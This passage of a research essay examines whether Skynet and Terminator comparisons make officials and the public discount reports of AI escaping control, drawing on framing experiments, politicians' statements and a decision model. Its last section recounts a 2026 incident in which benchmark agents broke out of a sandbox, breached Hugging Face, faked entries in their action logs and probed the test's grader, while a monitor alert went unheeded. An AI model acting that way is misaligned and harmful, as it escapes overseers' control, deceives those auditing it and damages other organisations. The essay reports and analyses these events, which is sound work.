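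Explaining what AI is may help more than avoiding certain verbs. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies public communication, describes tests of several definitions of AI. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as sentient or conscious. This partly supports Englander's habit of pointing out how AI differs from the film. But the tests addressed people's general idea of AI, and a reader of a breach report also needs to know what the particular system did.

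### Whole stories

Unlike these researchers, Appel, Krause and colleagues used films in their study, *Meaning Through Fiction*, though the robot they showed was friendly. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students then answered questions about humanlike robots that care for the elderly.

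Students who had watched the robot film felt they had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. Their ratings were a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were no more willing, overall, to use a robot themselves or for a relative. Students with a clearer idea did tend to feel more at ease with robots, and those who felt more at ease tended to be more willing to use them. Only the film was randomly assigned, however, so these two associations may be due to students who already liked robots.

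The gain in clarity is the best experimental support for the legibility view in these studies, because a story gave people a lasting sense that they understood an unfamiliar machine. Appel and colleagues asked students whether the idea was clear to them but did not test whether they understood it correctly. Someone who got a vivid idea of AI from *The Terminator* might report the same clarity about a machine that does not exist. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on willingness.

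Appel and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the opposite view. The psychologist David Rapp and his colleagues placed information in stories and later asked people factual questions. People used what they had read in a fantastical story less than what they had read in a realistic one, perhaps because they keep what they learn from fantasy separate from their knowledge of the real world. If a Skynet headline led readers to group a true report with fantasy, they would rely on it less, as the discounting view predicts. But Rapp's readers knew they were reading fiction, while a news report that mentions a film is still a news report. No one has tested whether such a reference is enough to make readers treat the report as fantasy.

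In three experiments published in 2018, the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris came closest to measuring what stories make people willing to do. People exposed to dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a brutal state, became more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, could be justified. Their trust in government and their confidence that they could influence politics did not fall, although many critics of the genre had assumed they would.

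So fiction can affect people's attitudes to action without making them more cynical. However, the action matched the plot, and stories about oppressive governments offer rebels as an obvious model. The heroes of *Terminator 2* blow up a laboratory, which is closer to rebellion than to a public inquiry. Neither those stories nor the film would do much to help an official win support for incident reporting rules.

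### What the researchers measured

The table sorts each study's main outcomes into worry, belief and action. Belief covers only whether people believed something they had just read, and action includes stated support or willingness to act.

| Study | Participants and material | Worry | Belief | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Skynet to Siri* | 176 students; one article in four versions | Measured; no effect from the alarming version | Not measured | Not measured |
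| Bingaman and colleagues | US national sample; a sentence and a picture | Not measured | Not measured | Support for developing, funding or banning AI; lower support for AI after the alarming text |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,205 Americans questioned twice; no assigned text | Not measured | Not measured | Same questions; science-fiction viewing alone made no difference |
| Mock articles, May 2024 | About 3,000 Americans; an article on benefits or risks | Expected harm rose by 0.80 of a seven-point scale | Not measured | Support for regulation rose by 0.21 |
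| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people; headlines | Concern about catastrophe rose | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 Americans; seven or eight pages | View of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 of a five-point scale after the Doomsday packet | Not measured | Not measured |
| Brauner and colleagues | 1,151 Germans; short articles on factory robots | Perceived risk was higher after negative articles | Negative articles seemed more doubtful | Not measured |
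| Appel and colleagues | 56 students; a whole film | Not measured | Not measured | Only willingness to use a robot; no overall effect |
| Jones and Paris | Three experiments; dystopian fiction | Not measured | Not measured | Willingness to justify radical action rose |

Among these experiments, only the one by Brauner and colleagues came close to asking people whether they believed what they had read. German participants read short newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. One article, for example, described market research suggesting that the robots would reduce serious injuries by 30 percent, while its counterpart described research suggesting a 30 percent increase. Participants then rated the article on several scales, including "convincing" to "doubtful" and "neutral" to "biased".

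Readers rated the negative articles worse on both measures, though the articles differed much more in how frightening they seemed. Every article carried the same picture and none mentioned a film, so an alarming claim can apparently lose some credibility without a film reference. This matters for the discounting view because people who doubt a report of an escaped AI may be doubting the escape itself, in which case taking Skynet out of the headline would not remove the doubt. Alternatively, readers may have known that factories usually install machines to make work safer. The experiment can't separate a dislike of bad news from a reasonable judgement about which claim was likelier.

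Hou and colleagues showed their Doomsday readers Anthropic's true and alarming account of the blackmail test, then gave them a quiz that asked what the model had threatened to do. They used the quiz to exclude anyone who had not read carefully. This established that 97 people had understood the account, but the researchers did not ask whether those people thought the test had happened as described.

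None of these researchers measured whether people believed a specific report that an AI system had escaped its operators' control, and none used officials as participants. The same is true of the experiments by Carpenter, Young and Horowitz on autonomous weapons. Ordinary opinion polls, such as those taken in the autumn of 2026, cannot fill the gap, because they ask how people feel after they have all seen the news in whatever form the press chose.

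The experiments therefore offer no direct evidence for the discounting view that science-fiction imagery makes a true report less credible, and the one test with a picture of Skynet found slight evidence of the opposite. But almost no one tested for a loss of credibility, so the lack of evidence does not refute the view. The legibility view has somewhat more support on worry, because explicit warnings reliably alarm people. Most of those warnings used plain language, though, so they provide little reason to add film imagery.

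### The missing experiment

An experiment to settle the question would show people the same report under either a plain headline saying that an AI agent had left its test environment or one calling the event a "Skynet moment". The incident should be real and well documented but little known, because people who had already seen it compared with Skynet on the news would have that comparison in mind whichever headline they read.

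Two more versions would help explain any difference. One would use an equally vivid comparison from real life, such as a prison break, to test whether any dramatic headline would have the same effect. The other would keep Skynet in the headline and add a sentence on how the incident differed from the film, as Englander does in conversation. Random assignment is essential. In Obozintsev's small sample of American news coverage, five of the nine items that mentioned fictional AI also used the Pandora's box frame, so outside an experiment the film reference tends to appear in a more alarming story.

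Researchers would first ask how likely it was, from 0 to 100 percent, that the event had happened as described. They would then ask what the system had done and how serious it was, and time the answers, because the legibility view concerns speed as well as understanding. Finally, they would give people a chance to act, such as by sending a message to their representative. An actual message is better evidence than a promise to write one, since the Norwich filmgoers made many promises but lost most of their urgency within a month.

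The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Suppose about half the people who see the plain version believe the report. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two versions, at the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the researchers need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d² = 3.92 / d²

people for each version, where d is the difference in the share who believe it. A difference of five percentage points requires about 1,570 people per version, and a difference of ten points about 390. An online survey of the public can manage either.

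Officials are harder to recruit. With 200 officials, 100 reading each of two versions, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. They could detect smaller differences with the same number of officials by giving each one several short reports of different incidents and randomly choosing which reports mention Skynet. They could then compare each official's answers to the reports with and without Skynet. The group should include the staff who decide what a minister reads, since a report that an adviser finds embarrassing may never reach anyone more senior.

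Researchers would also have to measure how much officials fear being judged alarmist. After asking whether an official believed a report, they would offer a real briefing on the incident and record who accepted. They would tell half the officials that acceptance was confidential and the other half that attendees' names would be published. Finally, they would ask each official whether colleagues would think less of a minister who raised the incident in public. The disarmament groups that turned away Sharkey's committee were worried about this kind of judgement.

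If officials who saw the Skynet headline thought the report was less likely to be true, better evidence, such as confirmation from the victim, could help. If they believed it just as readily but declined the briefing when their names would be public, more evidence would not help much. They would need a way to act on the report without being publicly associated with the science-fiction imagery.

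## Officials and the fear of seeming alarmist, 2023 to mid-2026

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, but between 2023 and mid-2026 many of them spoke in public about AI escaping control. Some warned of the danger while insisting they didn't want to alarm anyone. Some used a film to explain why they were worried, and others brought up *The Terminator* to say the real danger lay elsewhere. Officials' private remarks are harder to establish, because nearly all the accounts come from campaigners who want governments to act.

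### Warnings with a disclaimer

Rishi Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) is the clearest case of a leader giving a warning and playing it down at the same time. Sunak was then the British prime minister, and he spoke at the Royal Society in London on October 26, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. Then he told people not to lose sleep over it and added, "I don't want to be alarmist." He also pointed out that some experts thought it would never happen.

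He went on to argue that leaders had a duty to act because the danger, however unlikely, would have very serious consequences, and because many of the companies building AI were themselves warning of it. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international panel of experts like the one on climate change, steps he could defend even if the danger came to nothing. But he declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

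Sunak drew some mockery despite the disclaimer. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, a Spectator article on the speech, suggested that "Dr Doom" now suited him better than "Dr Death", a nickname he got during the Covid pandemic from a scientist who thought him too relaxed about infections. Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, raised a more substantial objection to the speech in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), noting that extrapolation is a very inexact process.

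Peter Kyle, science secretary in the next British government, was blunter than Sunak had been when he spoke at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it at all costs. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of scientists had published weeks earlier. Sunak had no such report to cite in 2023, which may partly explain the difference in tone, though comparing two politicians from rival parties can't show a trend.

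Sometimes the interviewer was the one to rule out science fiction. In 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if a system seemed to be getting out of control, "not like the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The exchange appears in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay by its president, Nate Soares. Setting Skynet aside may have made it easier for Vance to take the question seriously, but he might have given the same answer anyway, since his concern was China.

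### Films as an explanation

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023 with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The AP published the story on October 30, the day Biden signed an executive order requiring leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

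The story resembles that of Reagan and *WarGames*, but Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* much later in the policy process. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, describe months of earlier meetings with scientists, technology executives and civil society groups. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. Boak and O'Brien trace the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content to his concern about false images, but they don't connect any provision to the Entity, the film's rogue AI.

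The anecdote is better evidence about whether officials found it embarrassing to mention a film. Reed volunteered it in an interview about a major policy, so he evidently didn't expect it to make the president look foolish. It may have been safe to tell because the briefings had come first, so Reed could present the film as an extra.

Legislators more often mentioned science fiction to say that AI had gone beyond it. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that the idea of AI as smart as a human being was "very far from science fiction". In June 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, attacked a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. "I'm not voting for the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", she wrote. The Senate removed the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 the following month. Greene had used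 the name and ended up on the winning side, but the vote is weak evidence of how persuasive the name was, because she also objected on grounds of states' rights, as did many people who had no fear of Skynet.

Both remarks appear in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. The page collects 14 alarmed statements by politicians and other public figures. Only Blumenthal's and Greene's mention science fiction or a film. The rest compare AI with the atomic bomb, cite worried scientists or describe a loss of control. Soares and Yudkowsky chose the quotations and may have preferred sober ones, but the list shows that officials had many other ways to express alarm.

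A hearing of the House committee on China on June 25, 2025, supports the same conclusion. According to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress (2025), it began with familiar complaints about China's use of American chips and models, but members also discussed superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter report, quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, as saying that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe". A newsletter writer said this level of awareness would have been unthinkable only months earlier.

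### Films as a dismissal

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and former software developer, for years used the Terminator as an example of an AI danger that didn't worry him. Obernolte (2023), in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, contrasted "evil robots with red laser eyes" with the need to protect personal data. In the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that threats to privacy kept him up at night but such robots didn't. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), he complained that the average American, asked about the worst that AI could do, would describe a *Terminator* film.

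Obernolte worked on AI policy despite his joke. He led a House task force that held more than 15 hearings on AI, and by June 2026 his office was describing him as an author of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. His joke used the film to rank dangers. That could still have affected how people treated reports of loss of control, because a listener who learns to classify every story of disobedient AI as "evil robots" will initially give a true one the lowest priority.

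David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a similar argument on a podcast that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz posted on November 3, 2025, according to a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). "It's not the Terminator; it's 1984," he said, as quoted in Analytics Insight's *Crypto Czar David Sacks Warns AI Could Create an Orwellian Future*. He was worried about AI that lies and rewrites history to suit whoever holds power, as shown by the longer quotation in The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*.

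Sacks rejected one fictional comparison and offered another. He evidently didn't think that citing a novel made his own warning sound silly, perhaps because *1984* is a respectable book about governments and *The Terminator* is an action film about a robot. Sandberg's silliness heuristic would predict this. But Sacks also had policy reasons to prefer Orwell. He opposed most regulation of AI companies, and people want more of it when they fear machines escaping control and less when they fear official lies.

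Other members of the administration dismissed alarm without mentioning films. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained of an atmosphere of fear. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how far the position had moved by May 2026, when officials were discussing a formal government review of powerful models before release. This was similar to the Biden order that Donald Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models.

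Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to that company's Mythos model. Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the White House opposed letting more companies use it. The officials who had mocked the doomers saw that it could endanger systems they were responsible for. But the danger came from what people might do with Mythos, so officials could take it seriously and still find the idea of a disobedient machine like Skynet absurd.

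### What lawmakers told campaigners

The best-documented private conversations took place in Britain. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, began briefing members of the UK's parliaments in late 2024 and asking them to sign a statement. The statement says leading scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and it calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

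In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who led many of ControlAI's briefings, reports that the staffers and MPs who first saw the campaign's statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay that defends ControlAI's approach, reports that policy experts had also advised the group to stick to "current issues". Yet by mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, including some who signed without a meeting. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before meeting ControlAI, about 48.5 percent signed.

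García Martínez works for ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to a community that collaborates with it, a conflict of interest that the post declares. But the signatures are public, so the totals are easier to trust than anyone's impression of a meeting.

The advisers had overestimated how much other people would fear looking alarmist. The disarmament groups that turned away Sharkey's committee may have made the same mistake about killer robots. If everyone thinks a subject would embarrass everyone else, nobody raises it, and the silence seems to confirm the belief.

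García Martínez also describes how the fear faded. The first supporters were the hardest to win because they saw more risk in taking a stance. Once 40 to 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and further supporters were easier to win. A fear of standing alone would produce this pattern, but other changes could also have contributed. By then García Martínez had improved her explanations, fake sexual images made with AI had angered many MPs, and more constituents were writing in.

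García Martínez's account barely mentions films as an obstacle. Some lawmakers assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers, which is roughly the popular idea of Skynet. More often, the AI they knew seemed too weak to fear. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez jokes that a single robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. The joke fits the legibility view, but she recommends using real examples, and she got her signatures by showing lawmakers a list of famous scientists.

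Most of the signatories also lacked the power to act. They included backbenchers, members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By lgonza's count, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In March 2026 some MPs went further and proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote.

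In Washington, Soares found a sharper difference between private and public opinion. In 2025 he wrote that several members of Congress had privately praised his and Yudkowsky's forthcoming book, but none would endorse it publicly. He also recalled a dinner at which he had urged people who worried about AI to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official replied that he feared superintelligence would wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares tells what seems to be the same story with terrorists in place of Iran, so the details are uncertain. He does not name the official.

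Serving politicians and former officials responded differently to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. Most of the quoted endorsers from national security had left government, including Fiona Hill, formerly of the National Security Council, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. People who no longer need votes or promotion risk less by sounding alarmed. But serving politicians may also avoid endorsing a book with that title for other reasons, such as sharing the worry but rejecting the remedy, or thinking that writing a blurb isn't part of their job.

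Soares concedes that such evidence, including the California governor's veto of SB 1047, can support opposite conclusions. The bill would have required safety reports from AI companies. After the veto, one of its drafters decided that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares decided that it had been too timid, because politicians had taken it for ordinary business regulation and never heard that lives were at stake.

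No independent researcher appears to have asked legislators in confidence whether fear of ridicule keeps them quiet. The closest to a neutral account is a news report of a House roundtable on April 16, 2026, which the Office of Rep. Dave Min republished as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised one company's automated factories as the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen. By then, a congressman could ask about extinction in front of colleagues and reporters, and people enthusiastic about AI could draw on science fiction as easily as those worried about it.

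### The case for caution

Some who held back may simply have judged that the evidence was weak. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes new technology regulation, has made this case most fully. In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella calls the idea of AI turning against humans "the stuff of science fiction" and finds little evidence that people would lose ultimate control. He thought that governments had made poor decisions under pressure during Covid, and that the risks of AI would build slowly enough for governments to respond one problem at a time.

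His colleague Hodan Omaar offered a precedent for the argument in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. She recalled the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Newspapers spread the idea and some physicists wrote papers about it, but nothing happened, and halting the research would have been a mistake. Omaar thought that religious language such as "God-like AI" got in the way of honest work on the risks. The forum's title included "Doomsday Scenarios", so the Senate's leaders were evidently willing to use such language themselves.

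The collider is a good example of a false alarm, but physicists had a strong reason to dismiss it at the time, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without causing a disaster. Nobody has a comparable reassurance about advanced AI, and Omaar did not claim one. She wanted policymakers to study the danger, and proposed an institute to detect the arrival of human-level AI. Its model was the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which might not have reassured a politician afraid of the giggle factor.

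Others worried that alarm would lead to bad policy. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that "sci-fi-esque" talk of superintelligence could misdirect policy. A Fox News opinion piece argued that policymakers should never cite fictional scenarios as reasons to regulate, because America could lose its lead in AI and its citizens could lose the benefits. This is sound advice about evidence, since a film can't show that anything is likely, but it doesn't give officials a reason to discount a real report that someone has compared to a film.

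ITIF's own position also allowed for precaution. Its founder, Robert Atkinson, told the April 2026 roundtable that he didn't think AI was going to kill anyone present, but in the same answer he urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. He and Sunak both supported such funding, though they disagreed about how much to fear AI.

### The smoke-filled room

An official may have good reasons for staying calm, or may be staying calm because everyone else is. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed how strongly other people's calm can influence someone in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75 percent) reported the smoke before the test ended after six minutes.

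Ten other students each sat with two people who were secretly working for the researchers and had been told to glance at the smoke, shrug and go on writing. Only one of the ten reported the smoke. The others coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away from their papers.

Latané and Darley also put real participants together in eight groups of three. If each student had been as likely to act as the students who were alone, the chance that at least one member of a group would report the smoke would have been

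1 − 0.25³ = 0.98, or 98 percent.

Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. These are small numbers, but the gap is very large.

Asked about it later, the students who had stayed put said they had decided there was no fire, not that they had feared looking foolish. Some thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. Most denied that the others had influenced them. If officials are like these students, disbelieving a warning and being embarrassed by it are harder to separate than they seem, because people who see calm colleagues may come to believe that there is nothing to report.

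Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. People unsure about a danger watch how others react while trying to look calm themselves, so a group can stay seated because each member mistakes the others' composure for a sign that there is no danger. In his account, smoke under a door is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and the alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. Yudkowsky argued that there would be no such alarm for human-level AI, and that people waiting for one would wait until it was too late.

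García Martínez calls ControlAI's aim "common knowledge": each public signature showed the next lawmaker that someone else was worried. The analogy with the smoke experiment has a weak point. The researchers' helpers were acting, so their calm was not evidence of safety. A minister's calm colleagues may include someone who has read the reports and found them unconvincing, and it can be reasonable for the minister to learn from that. It is less reasonable if those colleagues are calm only because the minister is.

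Mentioning Skynet in a meeting of officials could help or hurt a warning that AI has escaped control. It gives people a name for the possible danger that everyone recognises immediately, but it also gives colleagues something to laugh at.

### When a warning is worth acting on

A simple decision rule shows how these pressures combine. Suppose an official puts the probability that a report is true at p. Acting on a false report costs F, which includes ridicule as well as wasted money and needless rules. Ignoring a true report costs M. If acting in time avoids M altogether, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. Acting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

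p > F / (F + M).

As an illustration, if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm (F) and a missed danger does 9 (M), the official should act on any report with more than a 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent, chance of being true. If someone has compared the incident to Skynet and the prospect of ridicule raises F to 3, the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25 percent, which is consistent with the discounting view. But the comparison may also make the danger more vivid, so that the official feels a miss would be twice as bad. With M at 18, the threshold falls to 3 / (3 + 18), or about 14 percent.

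In this example the imagery still leaves the official a little more reluctant to act than before. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so a comparison that makes a false alarm three times as bad for the official must also make a miss feel three times as bad, raising M to 27, to return the threshold to 10 percent. If it raised M further, the official would be more willing to act than after a plain report. Nobody has measured either effect on a real official. Sunak's speech can be read as an attempt to lower F by disclaiming alarm and to raise M by dwelling on the consequences.

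The quality of the evidence can matter more than either. In the earlier invented example about false alarms in the press, a reader who saw many film-like false stories put the chance that a new report was true at 23 percent. An official with that belief would act if the threshold were 10 or 14 percent, but not if it were 25. An official who read the more reliable press and put the chance at 47 percent would act at all three thresholds. Once a report is well confirmed, ignoring it makes sense only if the potential embarrassment is very great.

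The official and the public may also weigh the consequences differently. The official alone bears the ridicule, while everyone bears the harm from a missed danger, and the blame for it is easy to share. An official who feels only a third of M, or 3 units, has a threshold of 1 / (1 + 3), which is again 25 percent. Sounding alarmist would then be a problem for officials even if there were no science fiction about AI.

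F also depends on what the official does. An official who asks a general whether something could really happen loses almost nothing if the answer is no. Funding an institute to test models risks more, and ordering a company to switch off a data centre risks far more. Sunak chose the institute and put off the laws, which makes sense for someone who thinks the danger is unlikely but not negligible.

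## The Hugging Face breach and the argument over how to describe it, July to November 2026

Before July 2026, officials who worried about AI escaping control could point mostly to forecasts and staged tests. That month, Hugging Face discovered a breach of its systems, and another company admitted that its AI had carried it out.

### The breach

Hugging Face was the first to report the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, an attacker had entered part of the company's production systems, accessed some internal data and several credentials, and spread through internal clusters over a weekend. Staff concluded that an "autonomous AI agent system" had run the attack from start to finish. They did not know which model the system used or who was behind it, and they reported the attack to law enforcement.

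On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well they could hack. In each exercise, a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to see the most they could do. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have let them install software packages but not otherwise reach the internet. The models found flaws in the package system, used them to get online, and collected login credentials that people had left exposed. They then used those credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in.

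In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI traced the trouble to May 12, when an agent in training that couldn't get a file left a note in the package system asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test in progress, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the package system out of service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the holes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were online again by the next day.

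The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face cut them off. OpenAI noticed something wrong on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, and linked the two on July 20. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised any of this, and nobody there stopped it for more than a week, so it was a loss-of-control episode by the definition used here.

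OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the figures that most later accounts use. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, used a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

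METR and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) give only a rough total for the agents OpenAI launched, in the tens of thousands. Hugging Face also wrote of "tens of thousands", but it was counting automated actions, not agents. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6 percent of them used the board. But of the 533 agents METR examined that were active there as the attack began, over 90 percent took part.

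METR also corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, which much of the press had repeated. OpenAI had written that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR found that agents had worked out how to produce their flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

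This is a long way from Skynet, although some of it is unsettling. Agents researched ways to fake the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small faked entries. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the grader, not people. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank FAI, points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could still switch them off once it knew what they were doing.

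### How the film entered the coverage

The earliest reports were restrained. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) treated the case as a sign that AI was moving from assisting cyberattacks to leading them.

After OpenAI's admission, many headlines used the word "rogue". The German broadcaster DW published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The BBC's headline, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, was very similar, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* used the slightly more sceptical verb "blamed". Journalists seem to have supplied the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The company described models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a significant security incident".

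Other outlets described the breach differently. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) made it sound like an accident. The Washington Post's *For years, they worried AI might break free* (De Vynck, Tiku and Duncan, 2026) began with an old parable in which an AI told to make paper clips decides to use every human being as raw material. The parable is far less well known than *The Terminator*, but it fits the breach better because its AI does harm by taking a harmless task too far.

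Kellman and Bahr opened their July 26 AP article about "Skynet Day" with the line "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us" and wrote that Skynet now looked more like a forecast. They then mentioned the alien queen who learns to use a lift in *Aliens*, the velociraptors that open a door in *Jurassic Park*, and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their statement that the films' Skynet "is not at hand" comes well into the article, so someone who read only the first few paragraphs would have missed this correction.

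Ordinary readers also compared the breach to science fiction. "Literally the plot of terminator 2", one wrote beneath Hugging Face's disclosure. Another suggested *Terminator 3*, which is closer because Skynet spreads through the internet in that film. Both used the films to discuss an event they accepted as real.

By late August the coverage had divided. Axios was listing the "craziest discoveries", while The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compared the AI to a bear. It quoted Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who said of the agents' entry into other online accounts that it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". The writer Rao said that people at one pole of the dispute saw the beginnings of a machine civilisation, while those at the other saw an ordinary security failure with a badly built sandbox.

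### The marketing charge

Three days after OpenAI's admission, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned readers that the story served the company's interests. In *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (The Guardian, 2026), he recalled that in February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and declared it too risky to release. Thickstun thought the risks were overblown, and researchers without access to the model could learn little from the announcement. But it attracted attention far beyond the field, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. He sees a pattern in which OpenAI calls its AI dangerous and investors conclude that it is powerful. He also suspects that OpenAI wants protection from competitors and expects to be among the companies allowed to have powerful AI if governments limit it to those they trust.

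Thickstun didn't doubt the hack, which he called "remarkable evidence of cybersecurity expertise". Wilkins went further in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (2026), a Futurism article that drew on Thickstun's. He wrote that it remained to be seen whether OpenAI's account would stand up to scrutiny, and that Hugging Face's chief executive was "seemingly backing" it.

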